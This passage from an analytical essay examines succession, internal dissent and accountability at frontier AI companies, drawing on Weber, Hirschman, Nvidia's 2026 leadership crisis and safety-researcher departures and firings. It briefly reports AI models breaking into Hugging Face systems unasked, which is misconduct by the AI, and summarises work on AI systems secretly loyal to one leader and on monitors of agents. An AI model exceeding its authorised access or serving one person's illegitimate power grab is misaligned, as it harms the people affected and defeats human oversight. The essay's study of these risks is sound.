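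Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. In autocracies, θ was about 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest in those without parties or a legislature. They read this as support for Weber, who thought individuals mattered most where institutions were weak. By analogy, a change of leader should matter more at Meta, where nobody can outvote Mark Zuckerberg, than at Google DeepMind, where Demis Hassabis has superiors. Nobody can tell from this research whether the change would be for the better.

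It is also much harder to tell which leaders matter. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual national leaders' contributions to growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. A board may likewise be right that chief executives matter a great deal and still have little idea whether its own is unusually good.

### What happens to companies

Illness has one advantage over death as evidence because the leader usually comes back, so researchers can observe an absence without also observing a new person's decisions. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon matched Danish companies to hospital records. Profitability fell when the chief executive was in hospital, but other senior executives' stays had no similar effect. The losses were larger when the chief executive was young, when the company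 was growing or family-controlled, and in industries that depend on skilled people.

Two of those conditions, growth and dependence on skilled people, describe AI companies very well. But most of the Danish companies were small or medium-sized, where the chief executive may also handle routine tasks such as approving invoices, so even a two-week absence is disruptive. At a company with thousands of employees, the daily work would probably continue, but decisions that need one person's approval might stall.

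In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide compared the young companies of more than 500 Norwegian entrepreneurs who died with similar companies whose founders lived. After a founder's death, sales fell by about 60% on average and employment by about 17%. These effects lasted, and the companies were also less likely to survive. Founders with more education seemed especially hard to replace.

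Bruce Johnson, Robert Magee and colleagues (1985), in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*, studied 53 deaths of senior executives at public American companies. After allowing for market movements, the companies' share prices hardly changed on average, but they tended to rise when the executive was a founder and fall when he wasn't.

The two papers are about founders at opposite ends of their careers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Becker and Hvide. The Norwegian founders ran young companies, and many probably had nobody ready to take over. The American founders ran companies that had grown large enough to go public. Some may have stayed too long, and shareholders may have been unable to remove them. A founder's death could also allow a takeover that the founder would have blocked.

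More generally, a death measures the leader against whoever comes next:

change = successor's quality − leader's quality − cost of the handover

A company can lose a brilliant founder without much effect if the deputy is just as good, while the death of a mediocre founder with no deputy can be disastrous. Jones and Olken's average of zero is consistent with successors being as good as their predecessors overall and the disruption of the handover soon fading. In Norway, the company often did not survive the handover. None of these numbers measures the value of the leader alone, although boards and journalists often read them that way.

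### When a star dies

A leader can also hold back people who would do good work if she were gone. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened in the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a star's death, the star's former collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8.6% more there than they otherwise would have. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

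Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders by editing journals or awarding grants. Outsiders apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure in her own field. After her death, they were also slower to enter fields where her allies held influential positions.

Both effects seem likely when an AI company's chief scientist or chief executive leaves. The leader's closest colleagues lose a collaborator and a protector, and they may be less productive for a while. Someone who has thought for years that the company tests its models badly may finally get a hearing, unless the leader's friends still run the relevant teams. A company that measured only the first effect would overestimate its loss. But the gains may come more slowly than in a scientific field, or go to a competitor, because outsiders can't join a company until it hires them.

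### How authority passes on

Weber asked what followers do when a charismatic leader disappears and they want to keep going. His answers map fairly neatly onto companies.

| Route | An older example | A corporate equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Search for someone with the same gifts | The search for a new Dalai Lama | A board hires recruiters to find another visionary |
| Designation by the leader | Roman magistrates who named their successors | Steve Jobs recommended Tim Cook when he resigned from Apple in 2011 |
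| Choice by the leader's staff | Senior clergy who elect a bishop | Co-founders choose one of themselves |
| Heredity | Kings | The Ochs-Sulzberger family at the New York Times |
| Office | A priest whose powers come from ordination | A chief executive whose powers come from written rules |

(He also mentions oracles and drawing lots, which corporate boards have so far avoided.)

Most of these routes preserve some of the followers' belief in the original leader. If the leader picks the successor, followers who trusted the leader have a reason to trust the choice. If the disciples pick, they can claim to have understood the leader best. Office is different because it separates the power from the person. A Catholic priest can give a valid sacrament even if he is a bad man, and the congregation doesn't have to think he is exceptional. This separation is the most complete form of routinization,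 and a safety framework needs it to work under a chief executive whom nobody admires.

Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer (1986) compared two attempts at this in *Charisma and Its Routinization in Two Social Movement Organizations*. Both organizations dealt with alcoholism, and both had a founder with a powerful story of personal recovery. Bill Wilson co-founded Alcoholics Anonymous in 1935. Marty Mann, an early member, started what became the National Council on Alcoholism in 1944.

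Alcoholics Anonymous routinized Wilson's charisma well. It built an administration that could work without him, and it put his message into texts that any group could read aloud. Its meetings also spread his charisma, since each member who describes his own recovery repeats a little of what made Wilson persuasive. Wilson handed formal responsibility to a conference of elected delegates in 1955, 16 years before he died. The council did much less to routinize Mann's charisma. It relied heavily on her speeches and reputation, and it had no comparable ritual that could pass her appeal on to other people.

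We can't be sure from only two organizations which of these differences mattered. The comparison may also be unfair to Mann. Local groups in Alcoholics Anonymous need a room and some coffee, and the organization refuses outside donations. The council had to raise money and persuade politicians, and a famous founder is very useful for that work and hard to replace. AI companies are far more like the council here. But the lesson of Wilson's timing should still apply to them. He gave up authority while he was still around to tell members that the new arrangement was legitimate.

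### Huang's 11 days

Nvidia supplies chips and doesn't develop frontier models, so Huang had no pending decision about whether to release one. His case is useful because he had no special votes to protect him, so the board could let him go, and it did. Tully (2026), in *Nvidia had no succession plan when Jensen Huang quit*, puts his holding at 3.5% of the company, with one vote per share.

Huang had admitted an affair with a Chinese businesswoman, and CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) reports that US intelligence suspects her of spying for China. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about that. According to President Trump, Blanche also confirmed that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang talks succession, Trump,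 and therapy in his first all-hands meeting* (2026) reports that the directors had raised concerns about Huang's conduct and candor before they accepted his resignation. Huang has said that he supports the board's investigation and will cooperate.

Nvidia made Colette Kress interim chief executive while she remained finance chief, and it appointed Harvey Jones, a former head of the software company Synopsys, as its first chair. It also began searching for a permanent chief executive among internal and external candidates. As of 14 November, the directors were still choosing a recruitment firm. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Is Selecting a Firm for Permanent CEO Search* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the directors had contacted Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm.

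Nobody outside the company knows whether the board had an emergency plan that named Kress or whether it improvised. It clearly had no permanent successor ready. Huang, who was 63, had about 60 direct reports, so no deputy stood out. Kress had spent her career in finance, and Tully notes that her published résumé didn't include running a business. Two days before the resignation, the analyst Dan Ives told Silverman (2026), in *Who could replace Jensen Haung as Nvidia CEO?*, that finding a replacement internally would be "a stretch".

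Boards neglect succession planning for understandable reasons. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor, says in Marketplace's *Nvidia did not have a succession plan. Why?* (2026) that people tend to see a founder who is still chief executive as untouchable. The law professor Jill Fisch adds that a good plan requires other executives to start making decisions, and a chief executive may not want to give up that much power. A director who raises the subject can easily sound as if she wants the founder gone. Planning is also least urgent when the company is doing very well, and Nvidia's value had risen by more than $5 trillion in four years.

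On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Huang was still in charge when the quarter ended in October, so the results don't show how the company performs without him. He had offered to return if the board wanted him, but Jones said on the earnings call that it did not intend to reinstate him.

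*‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200,000 people had signed a petition for Huang's return by the next day, including Elon Musk and many current and former employees. The petition is weaker evidence about the staff than the 2023 letter for Sam Altman, because anyone could sign it, and Nvidia loses nothing if its board ignores the signature of a stranger who owns ten shares.

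Less than a week after ruling out a return, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and board member. Nvidia said on 23 November that the directors were now satisfied with his candor and that senior government officials had given them confidence that his return posed no national security risk. Trump, who had called for the reinstatement, took credit for it, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

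The governance experts CBS News interviewed thought the reversal damaged the board's credibility. In the directors' defense, if a possible security risk was the main reason to keep Huang out, and the government then told them there wasn't one, they had learned something important. But Ives told Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, that the board "knew it had no choice but to bring him back". If he was right, the government's assurances may have given the directors a respectable reason for something they would have had to do anyway. The public record isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because the assurances came from an administration that openly wanted Huang back.

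The investigations have continued. On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. He said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that the company had complied with export controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also disclosed two calls from Trump during his absence and an offer from Vice President JD Vance to make officials available to reassure the board. Senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing the directors.

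Weber's routes of succession do not include a head of government reinstating the old leader. This could easily happen at a frontier AI company, since governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. Directors who worry about whether employees will follow an interim chief executive may also have to worry about whether the president will work with her.

### What the share price can tell us

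Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher on the day Jensen Huang returned, adding roughly $1 trillion to the company's value. There are several reasons not to treat that gain as a measure of Huang's value to the company.

Economists start by removing the movement of the market. An abnormal return is the difference between what a share did and what it would ordinarily have done on such a day:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

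Here R is the share's return, M is the market's return, and α and β come from the share's past behavior. A β of 2 means the share usually moves by 2% when the market moves by 1%. Nolan reports that Nvidia was up about 34% at midday and the S&P 500 was up 5%. If α is close to zero and β is 2 (an assumed figure), the abnormal return is 34 − 10, or 24%. With a β of 1, it is 29%.

Huang's return set off the market rally, so subtracting the market's rise also subtracts part of the effect we want to measure. Investors had feared that without him Nvidia might stop supporting other AI companies, and his return lifted their shares too. Nvidia is also a large part of the index. If it made up 6%, its own rise would account for about 2 of the 5 points.

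Expectations are a bigger problem, because a share price moves only when investors learn something they hadn't expected. Suppose a company is worth 100 with its founder and 80 without him. A scandal breaks, and investors see a 70% chance that he will leave, so the shares fall to 86. When he resigns, they fall only to 82, because investors still see a 10% chance that he will come back. If he comes back, they rise to 100. The shares fell about 5% when he resigned and rose about 22% when he returned, although having him as leader was worth 20 throughout.

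Something like this may explain why Nvidia's shares moved so much less when Huang left. On 12 November they opened down 14% according to the Associated Press and 12% according to NBC, but Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reports that they were down only about 4% around midday. The scandal had been public for days, so investors had time to mark the shares down before he left. The shares fell sharply the following week, when the board ruled out his return, but so did other AI shares.

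The scandal and the security allegations make it impossible to isolate Huang's value even with perfect data. If investors thought he was a great chief executive but also expected his resignation to end a security problem, the good news partly offset the bad. His return came with a public statement that the government saw no security risk and with the president's enthusiastic support, which could be worth a great deal to a company that needs export licenses, whoever is chief executive. Johnson and his colleagues avoided most of this problem by studying sudden deaths, which rarely coincide with government announcements about the company.

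### A company that doesn't need a plan?

The day after his return, Huang told employees that Nvidia didn't need succession planning in the ordinary sense, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Tuesday Jensen Huang Said Nvidia Doesn't Need a Succession Plan* (2026). He said several capable leaders already ran different parts of the company and that a plan would create unnecessary hierarchy.

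This argument has some merit. A named successor can become a rival center of power, and the executives who were passed over may leave. A company with 60 experienced people at the top may also be less fragile than one with a single chosen successor. Jay Aldebert, a business adviser, made a similar point to Silverman before the resignation, recommending a team with shared responsibilities rather than a search for another founder.

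But Huang's argument doesn't cover who would settle a disagreement among the 60 in his absence. While he is there, he does. If he left again, the board would have the same problem it had on 12 November, made harder because everyone has seen it back down. *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days* (Petrone, 2026) argues that the board failed a succession test, and warns that nobody can refuse a CEO who can't be replaced.

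The 11 days were stressful for the board and investors, but they were hardly a test of whether the company could run without Huang. Nvidia plans its chips years ahead, so its engineers could have managed without him for much longer before any customer noticed.

The crisis left Nvidia with more formal oversight. Jones is still chair. A new committee of independent directors oversees national security risk and trade compliance, and the company is recruiting a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. These are offices in Weber's sense, and they could outlast Huang. But the people who hold them may not be able to refuse him anything, since the board that created these offices has just shown how much it needs him.

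### What AI companies have disclosed

Companies rarely publish the name of a chosen successor, and they have decent reasons not to. The person might leave, or a competitor might poach her. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have guidelines on succession, including in an emergency, but doesn't require them to name anyone. Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, has no equivalent rule. Companies mostly disclose the risk of losing a leader. In its annual report for 2023, Meta warned investors that Zuckerberg took part in "combat sports, extreme sports, and recreational aviation", and that the company could suffer if he became unavailable.

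OpenAI's clearest signal about succession is Greg Brockman's wider role. After a series of senior departures in 2026, he took on more responsibilities, including the company's products. He would be an obvious person to take over in an emergency. In Weber's terms, his succession would combine designation by the leader with choice from among the disciples.

A wider job isn't a succession plan, though, and it may make the company more fragile. If Altman and Brockman now do work that four or five executives used to share, fewer people at OpenAI have experience running large parts of it. The two men are also likely to leave together, as they did in 2023. A board that dismissed Altman over a serious disagreement could hardly count on Brockman to stay and carry out the opposite policy.

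In a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman said it would be a failure on his part if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI as its chief executive. This is an ambition rather than a plan, but it would be an extreme way to concentrate judgment. OpenAI's safety framework gives the chief executive the final decision on dangerous models.

Anthropic has disclosed far more about who would hold power after Dario Amodei left than about who would replace him as chief executive. If he left suddenly, the founders' special share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would work as before, because the votes don't belong to him. The board would appoint his successor. Daniela Amodei and Jared Kaplan are plausible candidates whom employees already know.

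If Kaplan were still the Responsible Scaling Officer and took over, however, he would hold both positions that must approve a Risk Report. Anthropic would need to appoint a new officer quickly or let one person give both approvals. Appointing him, the obvious successor from a safety point of view, would therefore remove the check the policy depends on, at least for a while.

Google has the simplest arrangement. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can appoint someone else to replace Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind. Pichai himself took over from a founder. Researchers might be less willing to follow the new leader, but it would be clear immediately who was in charge.

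Musk's votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, make his authority as secure as it could be while he is alive and interested. But about half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, which leaves fewer insiders with the standing to take over. At Tesla, another of his companies, shareholders approved a pay package in 2025 under which Musk can't earn the last portions of his award until he has helped the board develop a framework for choosing the next chief executive.

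## What happens when senior people disagree

A safety lead who thinks the chief executive is about to make a serious mistake usually can't outvote him. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called her options exit (leaving) and voice (trying to change the organization by arguing, complaining or protesting). He concluded that when people can leave easily, an organization may lose the critics it most needs.

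### Why the best critics leave first

Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. He concluded that the trucks were part of the problem, because the customers who cared most about good service switched to them first. Those customers would have complained loudest if they had been stuck with the trains. The railways could ignore their departure because public money covered the losses.

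Disagreement within a company can shrink because the people who disagree leave. Suppose 12 of 60 senior researchers think their company is taking too many risks, and each year rivals hire half of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others. After two years, before counting new hires, three of the roughly 42 researchers who remain are worried, so their share has fallen from 20% to 7%. The chief executive hears much less disagreement, although nobody has changed their mind.

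The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because a leader has more reason to listen to someone who might leave. Hirschman thought loyalty helped, since a loyal person argues for longer before leaving. But too much loyalty makes the threat of leaving empty. He discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them in advance, while the officials told themselves that policy would be even worse if they left.

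A researcher who thinks her company may cause a catastrophe is still exposed to it after she resigns, unlike a customer who can avoid a restaurant's bad food by not going back. Hirschman noticed that for harms like this, the real choice is between objecting from inside and objecting from outside. If the researcher resigns and says nothing, she gives up her influence without becoming any safer.

### The splits since 2018

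Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would avoid a conflict with Tesla's AI work. It has since said that he left after the other founders refused to give him control of a planned for-profit company or to merge OpenAI with Tesla. In a 2017 email that came out in litigation, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk they feared a structure that could let him become a dictator. Musk replied that they should either keep OpenAI a nonprofit or start something of their own. He founded xAI in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he plans to appeal the verdict in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

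Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six former colleagues. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that his group had its own vision of how to develop AI safely, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He rejected two common explanations for the split, OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and its decision to sell access to its models. Anthropic became one of OpenAI's closest competitors and a place for OpenAI's later critics to go.

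In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Leike joined Anthropic that month. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also worked on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), followed in August, but he said OpenAI's leaders had supported that work.

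Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, with the stated aim of building a safe superintelligence away from short-term commercial pressure. Mira Murati left OpenAI that September, saying she wanted time for her own exploration, and later founded Thinking Machines Lab. Two of her co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Neither Sutskever nor Murati mentioned distrusting Altman when they left, and Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI under its leaders, including Altman. Their accounts under oath were very different, so a new employee who relied on their farewell messages would have badly misjudged their views.

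Some departing employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticize it, and threatened in the paperwork to take their vested shares if they refused. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms.

### Does a split spread judgment?

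The hopeful view is that each split creates another company with its own opinion about what is safe, and that a careful competitor can set an example. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. If Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, they might never have persuaded it to publish one. But governments were also asking for such policies that autumn, so Anthropic can't take all the credit.

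The less hopeful view is that a split removes a veto and adds a competitor. Suppose a bold leader would approve an unsafe release 40% of the time, and a cautious colleague would approve it 10% of the time. If both have to approve and they judge independently, it goes ahead 4% of the time. Now suppose the colleague leaves and founds a company that can build the same model. The chance that at least one of the two companies releases it is

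1 − (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.46

or 46%, more than eleven times higher.

But this assumes that the colleague had a real veto. If the leader's opinion had always settled the matter, the original company would have released the model 40% of the time, and the split adds only six percentage points to the chance of a release. The cautious company might make up for that with its research or its example. Leaving therefore does the most harm when a critic has real influence, and little harm when everyone ignores her. Amodei may have been right that arguing was pointless, but people who are tired of an argument can misjudge whether they are losing it.

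A split can also spread judgment across the industry while concentrating it inside each company. People who leave with a founder have chosen to follow her, so they are probably less likely to contradict her than a random group of colleagues would be. The new companies are also less independent of each other than one would expect from their number. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab all have founders who once worked together. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Musk trial showed how much AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries".

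Each new company also makes the next departure easier. Leike could join a well-funded competitor that took his specialty seriously, a much better alternative than Amodei had in 2020. Having such alternatives probably made any threat to quit by OpenAI's remaining critics more believable, but it also meant that fewer critics stayed.

### Leaving and staying at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He argued that researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. *'Gambling with our lives'*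 (Associated Press, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

Coxon was not a senior leader, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Giving up money makes it easier to believe he was sincere, but it doesn't make him better informed. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify going faster.

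Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed at the company. He wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...".

Their chief executive, Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei also called for the industry to slow its improvement of frontier capabilities and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic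 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Nothing public connects Coxon and Hubinger to the pause. Amodei had been warning about AI for years, and Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems that summer. The two researchers may have made it easier for him to do what he already wanted to do.

The episode does show that a senior employee at Anthropic could say something alarming about the company and keep his job. That matters a lot, but it was a fairly easy test because Amodei largely agreed. A harder test would be a senior researcher publicly opposing a launch that Amodei wanted. Hubinger could also become like Johnson's doubters, with colleagues who admire his honesty but plan the next training run as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest checking for this by counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. A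 company could publish that number without revealing anything about its models.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

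OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but did not disclose the specifics.

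The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October and in posts of their own:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- **Wang** said the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, she said, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. By the letter's account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
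- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them, and that board members and top executives knew about the work. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking information about OpenAI's model designs to the press. They had heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised the matter with them.

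Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) says the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

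Both accounts could be partly true. A company that builds dangerous models needs to keep their designs secret, and disappearing messages make it very hard to check what somebody shared. But people who work with outside investigators have to share something, and the letter says OpenAI was still writing the rules for this during the investigation. An employee can break a rule in good faith if she doesn't know what it forbids. Without the messages or the findings of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished a serious breach or used a minor one to get rid of critics.

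The effect on everyone else is much the same whichever it was. Suppose a researcher has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks that a frank conversation with an evaluator carries a 2% chance of dismissal. The conversation then costs her an expected $60,000, while most of the benefit would go to other people, so she may well decide to say less. A clear rule would reduce that cost for anyone willing to follow it, which is why the three asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups.

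They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it didn't. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI named METR among the outside assessors it was bringing into the company. Korbak's departure could still make OpenAI's employees more guarded when METR asks them questions.

Speaking up had already failed at least once that year. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, citing a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. Constantin also reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. If both reports are accurate, the two employees had identified a problem that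 OpenAI could have fixed.

However, Korbak and colleagues say that people at the company could disagree openly before the firings, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Wang says she coined the term "pacing", and OpenAI used it in the title of its account of the summer's restrictions. So the staff influenced at least how OpenAI talked about slowing down, and possibly what it did.

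### When agents can do the work

A threat to resign works because the company would struggle to replace the person who makes it, but AI agents may be making that easier. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It puts the agents' success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. A person monitoring a run might also notice something worrying and object to it.

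Automation can weaken some researchers' positions while strengthening others'. Suppose a research program consists of 100 equal tasks, with one person on each, and agents take over 46 of them. If the company keeps all 100 people and does more research, each person accounts for almost twice as much output as before, so losing one reduces output more. If it wants only the same output, it needs just 54 people. Those who remain are harder to do without, but the chief executive has some choice about whom to keep and can favor people who agree with him.

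*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the extreme case. Seizing power illegitimately has always required the help of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a leader needs far fewer of them. Davidson and his co-authors worry especially about AI systems that are loyal to one person, perhaps secretly, and about a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems. The head of an AI company would be unusually well placed to obtain both.

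The report is mostly about taking over a country, but part of the argument applies to ordinary decisions inside a company. Today, a chief executive who wants to skip a safety test has to find people willing to skip it, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell a director. If AI agents run the tests, he may need to persuade only one or two people, and there would be fewer witnesses.

There are good objections to this. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of these fairly short tasks, and the figure covers only work that people chose to give them. A company also depends on chip suppliers, electricity, customers and governments, which loyal agents can't replace. Agents may also disobey. The models that broke into Hugging Face did something nobody at OpenAI had asked for, and a leader who has driven out his critics would have fewer people to help him notice such behavior. Developers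 can also train models to refuse. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic. Such training is a real obstacle to a leader, but a much weaker one if he can retrain the model.

Staff can use their leverage to protect a leader as well as restrain him, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. In the earlier example, dismissing the leader made sense for the board only if the chance of a mass departure was below 12.5%. If AI agents could do enough of the departed staff's work to halve the damage, that limit would rise to 25%. The agents would also halve a chief executive's losses when his critics quit. Automation therefore shifts power toward whoever has the formal right to give orders.

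## Arrangements that spread judgment, and their costs

Staff who can no longer rely on threatening to leave need another way to make a chief executive listen. Banks, NASA and AI companies have tried several, and all of them take time, cost money or reduce secrecy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes a useful test for them from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A leader is accountable to somebody who can find out what he is doing, make him justify it, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and rated frontier companies' voluntary commitments weakest in design. Those ratings are one person's judgment, as Rost admits, but Bovens's three conditions help explain why some arrangements would fail as soon as a chief executive turned against them.

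### Names on decisions

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an AI company enter every consequential decision in a register before acting on it. Each entry would name the people who supplied the evidence, anyone who challenged the plan, and the person who decided. It would also record whether the company could still undo the decision and, later, what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole entry. The public would get a summary that named anyone who overrode a warning but left out the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it.

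The committee in the earlier example approved a release because its founder had seen the same pattern before, but the minutes recorded only a unanimous vote. A register would also show that the founder spoke first and that nobody followed up the inconclusive test. The vote might well have gone the same way, but an investigator could later tell whose judgment had settled it.

The paper also proposes that companies name someone who can stop a training run or a release, and test that power in front of an outside observer. The test is sensible because a power that has never been used may not work. But the proposal starts with voluntary publication, so a chief executive who dislikes the idea can ignore it. The proposal has no track record yet, and three of the paper's four authors work on tools for this kind of review.

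Britain has made a version of this compulsory for its banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers because so many people shared responsibility for each mistake. A parliamentary commission in 2013 called this an "accountability firewall". Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, each bank has to give regulators a map of who is responsible for what, and the regulators approve senior managers before they start. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area if they show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally wanted to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect.

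A bank's chief executive can't opt out of the regime. In 2016 Jes Staley, who then ran Barclays, tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about a banker he had helped to recruit. The regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and he accepted their conclusions and apologized. They can therefore penalize a chief executive under the regime, but in this case they took two years and let him stay in the job, which he held until 2021.

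There is little evidence that the regime makes banks better run. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that it had improved individuals' behavior, but firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator otherwise. Fines have been rare and slow. In 2023 the authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had gone wrong five years earlier, and he settled the case. The rarity of fines could mean that managers now take more care or that they have little to fear. The regime also involves a lot of paperwork, and in July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes meant to halve the burden.

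Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An executive whose name is on a release may similarly block a model that would have helped many people, because nobody will blame her for benefits that never appeared. The researchers therefore propose judging her on whether she weighed the evidence properly, whatever the outcome, though they concede this only reduces the problem.

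### Engineers with their own authority

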